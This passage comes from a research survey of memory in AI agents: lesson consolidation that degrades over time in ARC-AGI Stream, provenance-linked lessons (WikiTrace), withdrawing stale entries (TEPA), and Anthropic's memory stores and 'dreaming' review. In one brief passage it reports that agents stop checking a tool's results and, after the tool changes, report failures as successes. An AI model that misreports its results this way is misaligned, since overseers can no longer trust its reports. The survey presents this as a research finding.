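Most of these experiments use tasks that closely resemble one another. The Game of 24 is the extreme case, but ALFWorld has only six types of chore, and AppWorld's tasks all use the same nine apps. An agent that learns how one app handles logins or long lists can use that knowledge for the rest of the test. The apps and websites also stay the same. Bi and colleagues present memory as a way to cope with sites that keep changing, but they tested Altrina on fixed copies, so no stored record could go out of date.

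Most of the tests also make success easy to recognise. ALFWorld reports when a chore is complete, AppWorld's code produces error messages, and Memp depends on success signals supplied by its benchmarks, which Fang and colleagues list as a limitation. An agent that drafts letters or plans a project may never find out whether its work was good. ReasoningBank and Dynamic Cheatsheet judge their own attempts, but they too did best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. The researchers measured task success, steps and cost, but not whether accumulated experience makes an agent less safe, which the later misevolution experiments tested.

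Finally, the streams of tasks are short. Altrina's test has 112 tasks, ReMe's AppWorld test has 168, and the WebArena comparison has fewer than 700, spread over several sites. Over a few hundred tasks, a store has little time to fill with outdated, conflicting or mistaken entries. Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes collapsed suddenly after only 60 updates, and in the ARC-AGI Stream experiments, memory could also get worse gradually as an agent kept updating it.

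## The ARC-AGI Stream experiments: memory that gets worse as it is updated

In many systems that store lessons, a language model merges, edits and shortens the earlier lessons as new trajectories arrive. This is called consolidation. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind ACE) studied the effects of consolidation over hundreds of tasks. They often gave the model correct solutions to learn from, so that bad experience could not explain a decline.

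### Puzzles of known types

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows several grids before and after the same kind of change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Zhang and colleagues built a test called ARC-AGI Stream, which generates puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to pick out objects with one of seven things to do to them. The rule might be to recolour the largest object or to mirror every object inside a frame. The model receives ten pairs of grids and writes a Python function that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Because the researchers know the type of every puzzle, they can see when a lesson mixes up two types.

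The agent has one store for past puzzles with their solutions and another for lessons. It can take three actions:

- **Retain** keeps a puzzle and its solution unchanged.
- **Delete** removes an entry.
- **Consolidate** turns saved puzzles into lessons, which can include merging them with earlier lessons.

In one version of the test, the agent must consolidate at every step and can't keep any puzzles for the next step. In another, it can freely choose to retain, delete or consolidate. In a third, it can only retain or delete, so it never writes a lesson.

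### Failing puzzles it had already solved

The best-known experiment used 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to these puzzles, then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its prompt. When it consolidated all 19 in one pass, it still solved 18. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, or 10 of 19, after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show that slightly more than half of the puzzles succeeded.)

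Both versions had the same puzzles and solutions, so the difference between them came from how the model updated its lessons. The fall from 100% is harder to interpret because a model may solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. In ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 70.0% with one-pass consolidation and 55.8% with step-by-step updates. Some of the original drop therefore probably came from choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had happened to solve.

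A larger test has a better baseline. It covers 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without memory.

| Memory | Average success per attempt | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

After one round, the average had hardly changed, but the model could no longer solve 11 of the puzzles in any run, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The early lessons made the model more reliable on most puzzles but unable to solve the rest. After ten rounds, its success rate on the puzzles it could still solve had also dropped, to about 64%.

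### Rise and decline on other tasks

Similar declines appeared outside ARC. On WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 64% of tasks when Agent Workflow Memory had built its routines from 8 examples. With 128 examples, it succeeded on 20%, the same as with no memory. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined through the hundredth, sometimes falling below the no-memory level.

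Zhang and colleagues also let four newer models manage their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything they had stored. Accuracy on 50 ARC-AGI Stream puzzles, in per cent, was as follows:

| Model | No memory | Best score | Step with best score | Score after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
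| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

The drop from the best score exaggerates the decline, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the last one. Each puzzle is also worth two percentage points, so GPT-5.5's rise from 78% to 80% amounts to one more puzzle solved. Comparing the last column with the first avoids the exaggeration. After 400 steps, two models scored 10 points lower than with no memory, one scored the same, and Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 8 points higher.

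Not every memory declines with updates. In ten-run tests of forced consolidation with GPT-5.4, accuracy rose from 56.2% after 100 steps to 59.0% after 400 when each update covered 32 puzzles. With one puzzle per update, accuracy fell from 51.8% to 43.2% over the same period. That erased most of the memory's benefit, but accuracy was still higher on average than the 38.6% scored without memory.

Prompt length doesn't explain the losses. When the researchers padded the prompt with thousands of unsolved puzzles, to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

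### Three ways a lesson goes wrong

Before a model can write a general lesson, it has to decide which experiences belong together. Under forced consolidation, GPT-5.4 often combined different types of puzzle. In one lesson about objects inside a frame, the rule was to find an object of the same shape outside the frame and use that object's colour to mark the centre of the one inside. No type of puzzle in the test has that rule. When the model could keep whole puzzles, its store included examples of all six types only after it had seen 568 puzzles. Consolidating each type separately worked better than pooling them.

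In the worst cases, the memory ends up covering only one type of puzzle. After ten rounds through the 19 puzzles, it held a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase it and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. GPT-5.4 then attempted a new puzzle whose rule was to remove all objects of one colour. Without memory, it wrote an eight-line program that solved all ten test grids. With the lesson, it mistook the colour for that of a frame, followed the stored procedure and failed on all ten.

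Rewriting a lesson can remove the conditions under which it applies. One ScienceWorld lesson was to use a lighter, fire or oven to change the state of a substance, although many of those tasks require cooling. In ALFWorld, lessons about moving objects misled the agent on tasks where it had to clean the object first. Rewriting can also remove details from a rule. One ARC lesson originally explained how to mirror the objects inside a frame. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and a still later one replaced recolouring with shifting.

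In a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks, the researchers compared a memory built only from the current task with one that consolidated all the tasks so far. The combined memory scored 203 points lower over the whole sequence. A language model rated the entries, and by its ratings the combined memory accumulated overly general lessons about five times as fast as the single-task memory and useless ones about 20 times as fast.

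When the model saw only one type of puzzle, its lessons overfit to the examples. It kept solving exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

The researchers also showed GPT-5.4 its failed attempts, hoping it would remove bad lessons. Instead, it treated a recurring error in the failed programs as a deliberate step and wrote two lessons about an operation that none of the puzzles used.

Zhang explains the decline as a loop in *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, a web summary of the research. At each update, the model writes a plausible-sounding lesson, which it treats as fact at the next update. Unusual details are the most likely to disappear, so the memory drifts towards the model's own idea of a good lesson. In one example, GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times. The lesson was originally about recolouring the largest object, but the final version referred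 to "a derived per-object numeric attribute" and no longer mentioned size. Repeated rewriting had the same effect on skills written by experts in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*.

### Which part of the update does the damage

To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues restricted the information and actions available to GPT-5.4 when it updated its lessons. These results are for one puzzle per update, after 400 steps.

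| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See earlier lessons and rewrite them | 43.2% |
| See earlier lessons but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See earlier lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Even the best set of lessons scored below the solutions it came from, so the model lost some information the first time it summarised a puzzle. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but its figures don't clearly support this. Banning rewriting gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the earlier lessons gained another 20. The first score varied by about 7 points between runs, and the middle three scores have no margin of error. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons brought no clear benefit, and duplicates eventually overfilled the context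 window.

Two studies of memory for facts also found that rewriting made answers worse. In *PACMI* (2026), letting a model overwrite stored facts cut accuracy on questions about the past to 42%, because the earlier values no longer existed. *AtomMem* (2026) compared a system that rewrote a fact whenever it received new information on the same subject with one that did so only when two facts conflicted. The second system gave better answers, with 301 rewrites compared with 959 for the first.

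### Raw trajectories as a control

Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent does better on ALFWorld with lessons drawn from trajectories than with the trajectories themselves, repeating each test four times. They shortened the trajectories individually but never merged them. Success rates are in per cent.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All trajectories | 91.1 | 81.9 |
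| 16 trajectories | 76.8 | 69.1 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

A trajectory preserves the order of the steps and the situation in which each one worked, so an agent can wait to generalise until it has a new task, as CHEF did.

When the ARC agent could choose its actions, it stored mostly whole puzzles and wrote few lessons. Nearly all of its improvement came from the puzzles, and with the lessons alone it did no better than with no memory. Letting the agent choose did not always beat forcing it to consolidate. In ten-run tests with one puzzle per update, the agent scored 49.0% when it could choose and 43.2% when forced to consolidate, but with eight puzzles per update the scores were 39.8% and 47.8%.

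Raw storage also had an advantage on ARC because the stored solutions were correct programs for the same six types of puzzle as the test puzzles, so the model could often copy most of the code. The results were less one-sided on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with ACE, 68% with no memory and 66% with all the trajectories. In Ouyang and colleagues' WebArena tests, ReasoningBank's short notes had also beaten whole trajectories.

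An agent can't keep adding trajectories to its prompt forever. In *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse*, Gupta, Choudhary and Upadhyay (2026) ran an agent through 5,000 simulated crafting tasks and kept its whole memory of short notes in the prompt. The memory grew by about 130 tokens per task. Between tasks 2,000 and 2,250 it passed GPT-5.4-mini's 272,000-token limit, and every test after that failed. Whole trajectories would reach the limit much sooner, since only 54 would fit at 5,000 tokens each.

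The agent could retrieve a few trajectories instead, but then it depends on finding the right ones. In the ALFWorld test, GPT-5.4-mini's score fell by 14 points when it had only 16 trajectories. Zhang and colleagues add that raw records are hard to combine. An agent may have one record of mirroring the largest object and another of recolouring everything inside a frame. To mirror the objects inside a frame, it has to separate which objects each rule selects from what the rule does to them. A good lesson would already make that separation. They therefore recommend keeping the original records and consolidating them later and selectively.

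### WikiTrace: lessons that lead back to their source

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* examines how memory causes failures on tasks an agent can already do. It covers 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, using five different memory systems. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and classified the cause:

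- In 70 cases, the agent followed a stored item that was wrong.
- In 41, the item was valid but did not apply to the task.
- In 45, the agent misused a valid item.
- In 28, it followed one item when the memory contained a better one.
- In 171, the failure had no visible link to the memory.

The agent had thus followed a stored item in 52% of the failures. In one failure, an ExpeL lesson said that an ALFWorld task was complete once an object was next to a lit lamp. The trajectory from which the lesson was drawn contradicted it, but the agent had no way to see that trajectory.

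WikiTrace, the system proposed in the paper, provides one. After each practice run, a model writes up to three lessons, each linked to an explanation of why the run succeeded or failed and to the full trajectory. WikiTrace never merges or edits the lessons. On a new task, the agent reads all of them. It is instructed to open a lesson's source when the lesson is too vague, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

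The researchers tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including ALFWorld, AppWorld and customer service for a shop. The agent averaged 79.5% with no memory, between 80.3% and 81.7% with ExpeL, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, and 90.2% with WikiTrace. It scored 87.0% with WikiTrace's lessons but no access to their sources, so the lessons accounted for most of the gain.

The links mattered more for preventing new failures. With WikiTrace, the agent failed 4.5% of the tasks it had mostly solved without memory, compared with 6.5% when it had only the lessons. When the researchers ran the agent again without memory, it failed 9.7% of them. Researchers who ignored this variation between runs would attribute to memory many failures that would have happened anyway.

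WikiTrace has not been tested under the conditions that caused trouble on ARC, because its memory was completed before the test and not updated during it. It also gives the agent every lesson at the start of each task, which would eventually fill the context window if lessons kept accumulating.

An easier remedy is to warn the model that its memory may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to search for a better prompt to use with their damaged ARC memory. The resulting prompt instructed the model to treat stored strategies as tentative hints and ignore any that conflicted with its own reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% without any change to the memory.

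### Do agents follow their lessons at all?

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents depend on their stored experience by tampering with it. They removed the content of trajectories, shuffled their steps or substituted trajectories from unrelated tasks, and altered lessons in similar ways. In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, damaging the trajectories usually lowered performance sharply, while damaging the lessons often made little difference.

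The results for ReasoningBank are more surprising, since it stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four groups of WebArena tasks. But replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless strings of symbols had little effect and sometimes helped slightly. Some of ReasoningBank's gain may therefore come from having a block of text in that part of the prompt, whatever the text contains. A comparison with an empty memory can't detect this, so a test would need something like an equally long note with no useful content.

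The researchers suggest that agents neglect lessons because many are too vague to act on, models give more weight to the current task's recent steps, and some questions can be answered without outside help. Tampering with either kind of memory barely changed the scores on two sets of factual questions, which supports the third reason.

An agent can ignore most lessons and still follow a few bad ones, so this is consistent with the ARC agent applying a wrong lesson line by line. Zhao and colleagues looked at WebArena tasks that agents failed only when they had lessons. The agents drifted to a different goal, relied on wrong assumptions about a page or stopped before checking the result. Drifting was the most common of these failures for the two smaller models, and made up 79% of them for Qwen3-32B on the shopping site.

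Agents can overlook plain facts too. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) describes 55 cases in which the memory system had retrieved the correct, up-to-date value, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them.

### When the facts change

A lesson that is accurate when the agent writes it can later become wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with tasks in which the tool that worked changed without notice. An agent that kept every memory entry did well until the change. Afterwards it succeeded on only 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory, because its entries still recommended the old tool.

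Their own system, TEPA, files each entry under a key, such as the kind of task, and counts how often later results support it (s) or contradict it (f). It estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. An entry that has worked eight times would need 21 contradictions to fall that low, so a second rule looks only at recent results and withdraws an entry if about two-thirds or more have failed. TEPA moves withdrawn entries to an archive, where people can still inspect them. It succeeded on 95.0% of tasks after the change.

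A simple program chose the actions, so these figures measure how the storage rules behave, but not how a language model would. TEPA also needs to recognise when two entries are about the same thing, which is easy for a customer's address and hard for general advice. In a separate test of changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that also tried out new entries before using them did far better than keeping everything, but over the whole test it did no better than having no memory.

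Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In *When Memory Lies* (2026), GPT-4o had to navigate a simulated space with deadly holes. With an outdated memory of the layout, it succeeded 14.4% of the time and died 74.4% of the time. With no memory, it succeeded 28.8% of the time and died 28.0% of the time. *Experience Rot* (2026) found that agents stop checking a tool's results after using it successfully. If the tool then changes without notice, they report failures as successes. Labelling memories with the tool's version didn't reliably help. Checking the stored result did, but it required extra model calls.

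Agents are also better at keeping old knowledge than at replacing it. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), researchers changed some facts in an agent's environment and left others alone. By the fourth task after the change, 19 of 20 models had preserved more of the unchanged facts than they had updated of the changed ones. One model recorded the new identifiers in its memory but left the old ones in a skill file, so its stored knowledge contradicted itself.

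### Can anything warn of a decline?

One proposed way to detect a failing memory without testing the agent is to check for crowding, in which rewriting makes entries more and more alike. Crowding should make it harder for the agent to retrieve the right entry, and the average cosine similarity between the entries' embeddings should rise before performance falls.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on 805 saved copies of agents' memories, covering 13 memory methods. They chose their measures and criteria for success before looking at the accuracy figures. Average similarity gave no advance warning, since in the median case it changed at the same time as accuracy dropped. None of the 13 other measures passed the test. The most promising was the distance between each entry and its nearest neighbour, which changed a median of 50 tasks before accuracy dropped, but this result was not significant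 once they corrected for the number of measures tried. They could compare the timing in at most 18 series, so they may have missed a weak signal.

A second analysis looked for changes that occurred before the first test after an agent's best score. It did find early signs of crowding among the most similar entries, but the number of entries changed just as early, so the more complicated measures added little.

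The researchers then trained programs to predict failure from all these measures and applied them to the long crafting runs. For memories with a size limit, none of which collapsed, 56.9% of the predictions were false alarms. For the memory that had outgrown the context window, the programs detected only 18% of the failures, although counting tokens would have predicted them.

### The case for a no-memory baseline

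Without a reliable warning sign, the only way to know whether a memory still helps is to run the agent with and without it. A bad lesson can make an agent fail a task it could already do, whereas a bad rule in PRODIGY only slowed the system down.

Simple alternatives are often hard to beat. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, describes a benchmark on which an agent that just kept its recent history in the prompt did better than several purpose-built memory systems. The survey also cites a study in which the harm from memory appeared only when the researchers controlled how often the tasks let the agent reuse what it had learned.

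Developers also have to repeat the baseline run as the memory grows, because an early gain can disappear, as it did for Agent Workflow Memory on WebShop.

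## Claude: memory files, skill files and scheduled review in a commercial agent

Anthropic's Claude combines several of these methods in one commercial product. Developers can give it written procedures, let it keep notes between sessions, and run a separate process that checks and reorganises the notes. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced a tool for reading and writing memory files on 29 September 2025, and skill files followed in October. Hosted memory stores entered public beta on 23 April 2026, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Managed Agents Memory* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic announced the review process, which it calls dreaming.

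### Skill files

A skill folder may hold reference documents as well as scripts, and its instruction file opens with a name and a short description. An invented skill for expense claims might begin like this:

```
name: expense-claim
description: Checks receipts against company policy and fills in
the claim form. Use when someone wants travel or meal costs repaid.
```

The agent loads a skill in stages:

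1. At the start of a session, it sees only the names and descriptions of the available skills.
2. If a description fits the task, it opens the full instructions.
3. It opens the other files only if it needs them, and it can run a script without reading the code.

Loading only the skill descriptions at first saves a lot of room in the context window. Forty skills of 3,000 tokens each would take up 120,000 tokens if the agent loaded them all. Forty descriptions of 50 tokens each take up 2,000, and opening one skill adds 3,000.

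Voyager found its programs by comparing embeddings, but Claude reads the skills' descriptions and chooses which to load. It can therefore overlook a good skill if the description is vague. That may be one reason human-written skills helped much less in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* once agents had to decide which ones to load.

### Memory stores

Skills usually contain procedures someone prepared in advance, whereas the agent writes memory files as it works. With the 2025 memory tool, developers store these files on their own systems. The agent opens them as needed, because loading everything at once could overwhelm the context window, as Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains.

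In Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic also runs the agent, the memory store is a directory of files that persists between sessions. Several agents can share a store with different permissions. Anthropic's example is a company-wide store that agents can only read and a store for each user that they can also write to. A mistaken note from one user's session then can't spread to everyone through the company-wide store.

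Besides undoing changes, developers can export the files, remove sensitive content from the history, and archive or permanently delete a whole store. According to i-SCOOP, archiving makes a store read-only, prevents new sessions from using it and can't be reversed. Permanent deletion removes every version of every memory, so it would also remove the record of how a bad note got there.

### Four layers of memory

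Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), published on 6 November, describes how these files fit into a larger design. It covers only what Claude keeps between sessions, so it leaves out learning within a single conversation and the summaries that let a long conversation continue in a new context window. 박 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기*, a Korean account of the post, sets out the four layers:

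| Layer | What it contains | How a later session uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and observations | Searches or rereads it to check what happened |
| Notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent judged important | Opens the relevant files |
| Wiki | Pages on particular topics, with links between them | Follows the links to what it needs |
| Injected text | A short text for every session | Has it in the context window from the start |

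The last layer is useful because the agent receives it even when nothing prompts a search. But it takes up tokens in every session, and an error in it can affect all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the others. Its documentation warns that the model follows long instruction files less reliably.

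### What happens in dreaming

An agent taking notes during a task has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter later. Dreaming postpones part of that decision until the outcome is known. The name refers to how the human brain consolidates memories during sleep. The technical precedent is sleep-time compute, in which a model uses the time between requests to reorganise information it already has. Researchers at the company Letta and the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the idea.

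SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported the launch of dreaming for Managed Agents on 6 May. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature*, a dreaming run reads an existing memory store and, optionally, up to 100 past sessions. It removes duplicates and outdated entries, looks for recurring mistakes and successful methods, and writes a new store. The old store stays intact, so developers can revert to it if the new one is worse.

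Dreaming is a form of consolidation, which made memory worse in many of the ARC-AGI Stream experiments. The main difference is that a dreaming run can check a note against its source transcript, whereas the ARC agent often had only its earlier lessons. This design is close to Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep the original records and consolidate later. However, a language model still interprets the transcript and writes the new note.

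### Database questions: guesses and checked rules

*会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the experiments in Anthropic's post in detail. One used a task from Continual Learning Bench in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, Claude sees the correct answer and can write a note. The next question starts a new session, and only the memory directory carries over.

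To learn from a mistake, the agent has to record it, suggest a cause, test the suggestion and turn the result into a rule. Claude models differed in how far they got:

- **Sonnet 4.6** left scattered files of guesses that it had never tested.
- **Opus 4.7** combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- **Sonnet 5** marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections to wrong ones.
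- **Opus 5** was the first to complete the process. Most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about likely mistakes.

Untested guesses cause trouble because the agent may take them for facts in a later session. Suppose the agent reports the wrong sales total because it included cancelled orders, and notes that the date format was probably to blame. In the next session, it changes the date format, includes the cancelled orders again and gets another wrong total.

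Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, compared with nine times in ten for Sonnet 5. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and test its guesses explicitly, its score nearly doubled. Because the instruction changed both habits, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier loss came from bad guesses and how much from unread files.

박 gives the average scores of newer models with and without memory:

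| Model | No memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | About 0.82 | About 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Memory helped all three models, but the two newest gained less than Opus 5. They started from a higher score and finished only slightly ahead of it. The task also gives the agent the correct answer every time, which made a large difference to ACE on financial labelling.

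Anthropic also tested specific note-taking rules, one at a time. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. The company concluded that recent models need to know what the memory is for, but do better when they choose what to record. This result alone doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because a rule that bans notes on successes is particularly restrictive.

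### Pokémon Red

In a second experiment, Claude played *Pokémon Red*, a long role-playing game in which badges mark the player's progress. 机器之心 compares two models after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, had one badge and had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a separate file for each battle, item and character it came across. Fable 5 had four badges and had written ten files, nine of them in two folders.

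The game changes constantly, so Sonnet 3.7's detailed records kept going out of date, and it spent more and more time on them. Near step 10,000, it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did not move in the game.

Fable 5 did not record anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. Its top-level file held its current goals, plans for upcoming battles and its own rules for using memory, while the folders held routes and strategies. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

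This comparison can't show how much of the progress was due to memory. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have got further than Sonnet 3.7 even if both had the same notes. A fairer test would run each model with the other's folder, or with none.

A short note can also be wrong. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then made a note to change the timing after three or more failures. But catching a Pokémon depends partly on chance, so one success is weak evidence that the timing made a difference.

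A mistake about location did more damage. The player crosses Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way drop near the entrance leads back to the earlier part of the route. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center as a landmark, but noted that it was east of the mountain when it was to the west. When Claude left the building, it recorded that it had finished Mt. Moon, then walked the wrong way and went over the drop. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude thought it had ended up there by walking too far west, and it kept the false note.

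A dreaming run compared the notes with the transcript and corrected the error. Anthropic then continued the game from this point twice, once with the corrected notes and once with the originals. With the corrected notes, Claude went back through the mountain and reached Cerulean City, the next stop. In the other run, it went over the same drop three times, said it would stop, continued only because an automatic reply told it to, and never reached the city. The comparison shows that one false note can block progress and that checking the notes against the transcript can reveal the error, but a single example can't show how often dreaming finds such errors or introduces new ones.

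### Company documents and legal briefs

Dreaming can also build the wiki layer. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The files contained about 420 million tokens, far too many for a context window. Opus 5 agents explored them over 128 sessions, each continuing from the one before. The agents wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked statements against the original files.

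Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the files and measured the share of grading criteria that the answers met. With the wiki as the only source, the score rose from 13% after two sessions to 48% after 128. Search alone scored 53%. Wiki and search together scored 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

The steady improvement suggests that repeated updates don't have to ruin a memory if the agent can return to the sources. The advantage over search is less certain, because the 8-point difference comes from only 25 questions. Building the wiki also uses tokens. If each of the 128 sessions used a million, the agent would have to answer 6,400 questions with the wiki to save as many tokens as it took to build.

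The wiki's value depended on how the information was spread across the files. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several documents, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, a search of one document could usually find each point, and the wiki gave no clear gain. In a third case, Claude reorganised the material without condensing it, turning ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 wiki pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

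Better instructions also helped in a simulated company purchase. At first, several agents filled in a shared table of contract terms, overwriting one another's work and leaving out some terms. Their brief covered 41 of 57 required facts, or 72%. Claude studied the failures and rewrote the instructions so that one agent wrote a page for each contract and quoted its terms exactly. Coverage rose to 100%, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a short Chinese account. Since the new instructions were based on mistakes in the same brief, they might work less well for another purchase.

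Yang also lists remaining problems: taking notes uses computation that could go to the task, dreaming requires extra computation, and no system has the resources to recheck every memory all the time.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenClaw

Memory in consumer chatbots is mostly about the user. The basic method, according to Dobson (2026) in *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI*, is to place selected summaries of earlier conversations next to the current prompt. OpenAI's ChatGPT was the first major chatbot to do this, and an April 2025 upgrade let it draw on more of a user's past chats. OpenAI now has its own process called dreaming, which *Moving faster than policy* describes as updating memories automatically, without an explicit request to save something. It aims to carry forward useful context, follow the user's preferences and stay current. OpenAI also cut the computation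 this takes to about a fifth, which matters with hundreds of millions of users.

In March 2026, Google introduced a way to move memories from other assistants into Gemini. The user asks the old assistant for a summary and pastes it into Gemini. Gaertner (2026), in *A Durable Synthesis of You*, objects that such a summary contains a system's interpretation of what the user meant, assembled from remarks over months of chats. Moving the summary to another company also leaves behind the conversations that could show whether it is right.

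OpenClaw, an open-source agent, keeps daily notes and a separate long-term memory file. Without its optional dreaming feature, the agent has to decide what to put in each, according to *The Architecture of Forgetting*. Other developers use a wiki design proposed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In the version that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the original sources never change, a model maintains linked pages based on them, and a separate file contains instructions for keeping those pages consistent.

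### Customer claims and outside tests

Anthropic's best-known customer example is Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents*, a transcript of an Anthropic talk, attributes a 90% drop in first-pass mistakes by Rakuten's internal agents to memory. Build Fast with AI reports a 97% drop, with 27% lower costs and 34% shorter delays. These figures show that a customer is satisfied, but they can't replace a controlled comparison with the same agents without memory.

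Experience outside Anthropic has been less encouraging. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, reports that letting agents search their past transcripts had no benefit on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from transcripts also helped little without a person involved. The author's company had built a product around the idea, so it had reason to hope for a better result. Transcripts may add little in software because the code already records much of what past work achieved.

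The most systematic outside test is from Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*. It uses 25 types of grid puzzle, each of which comes back eight times with new grids. The agent can buy worked examples or submit an answer, and each example or wrong answer costs one point. A failed puzzle costs the full budget of 16. If U₀ is the average share of the budget used with memory wiped before every puzzle, and U is the share used with memory, then

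share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀

An agent that uses 40% of its budget without memory and 30% with it has a share saved of 0.25. For comparison, the test also includes a very simple program that keeps every example it has bought and shows it again at no charge to its budget. Its share saved was 0.37 with one model and 0.44 with another.

Lenton and colleagues tested three agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. The main experiments did not use Claude. Under their standard instructions, the harnesses mostly saved nothing measurable. The exception was the prime-agent harness with GLM-5.3 Flash, which saved 0.25 on new versions of familiar puzzles, less than the simple rival saved.

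GLM wrote a rule for every puzzle type, but prime-agent showed it only six memory entries at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known. As a result, GLM received the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. The short text Claude Code loads at the start of a session must also be chosen in advance, so it avoids the same failure only if its index leads the agent to the right file.

With GPT-6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, the harnesses failed in different ways:

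- prime-agent kept an entry for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which it never did.
- hermes-agent loaded its skills every time, but they contained only general advice.
- OpenClaw never moved anything into long-term memory.

Telling the model to save generously raised prime-agent's saved share to 0.42 but made no clear difference to the other two harnesses. Much more specific instructions told the model to write a Python program for each type of puzzle, check it against the examples, save it and reuse it. These worked with all three harnesses, giving saved shares between 0.62 and 0.72.

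This seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to leave such decisions to the model, but the models, tasks and guidance differ. Anthropic's unsuccessful rule restricted what Claude could record, while these instructions supplied a complete method and a way to test each item. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that an agent can run a saved program against its recorded history and see at once where it fails, but can only reread a written rule and judge whether it fits. Claude's dreaming runs check most notes by rereading and judging them.

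Even the detailed instructions didn't help with unfamiliar puzzles. None of the harnesses saved a measurable amount on 100 new types, although these shared many building blocks with the old ones. But when Lenton and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3.5-9B to imitate GLM's moves in the same harness, it saved 0.57 on familiar types and 0.29 on new ones. Part of what it learned was how to operate the harness, and the method requires a stronger model to imitate.

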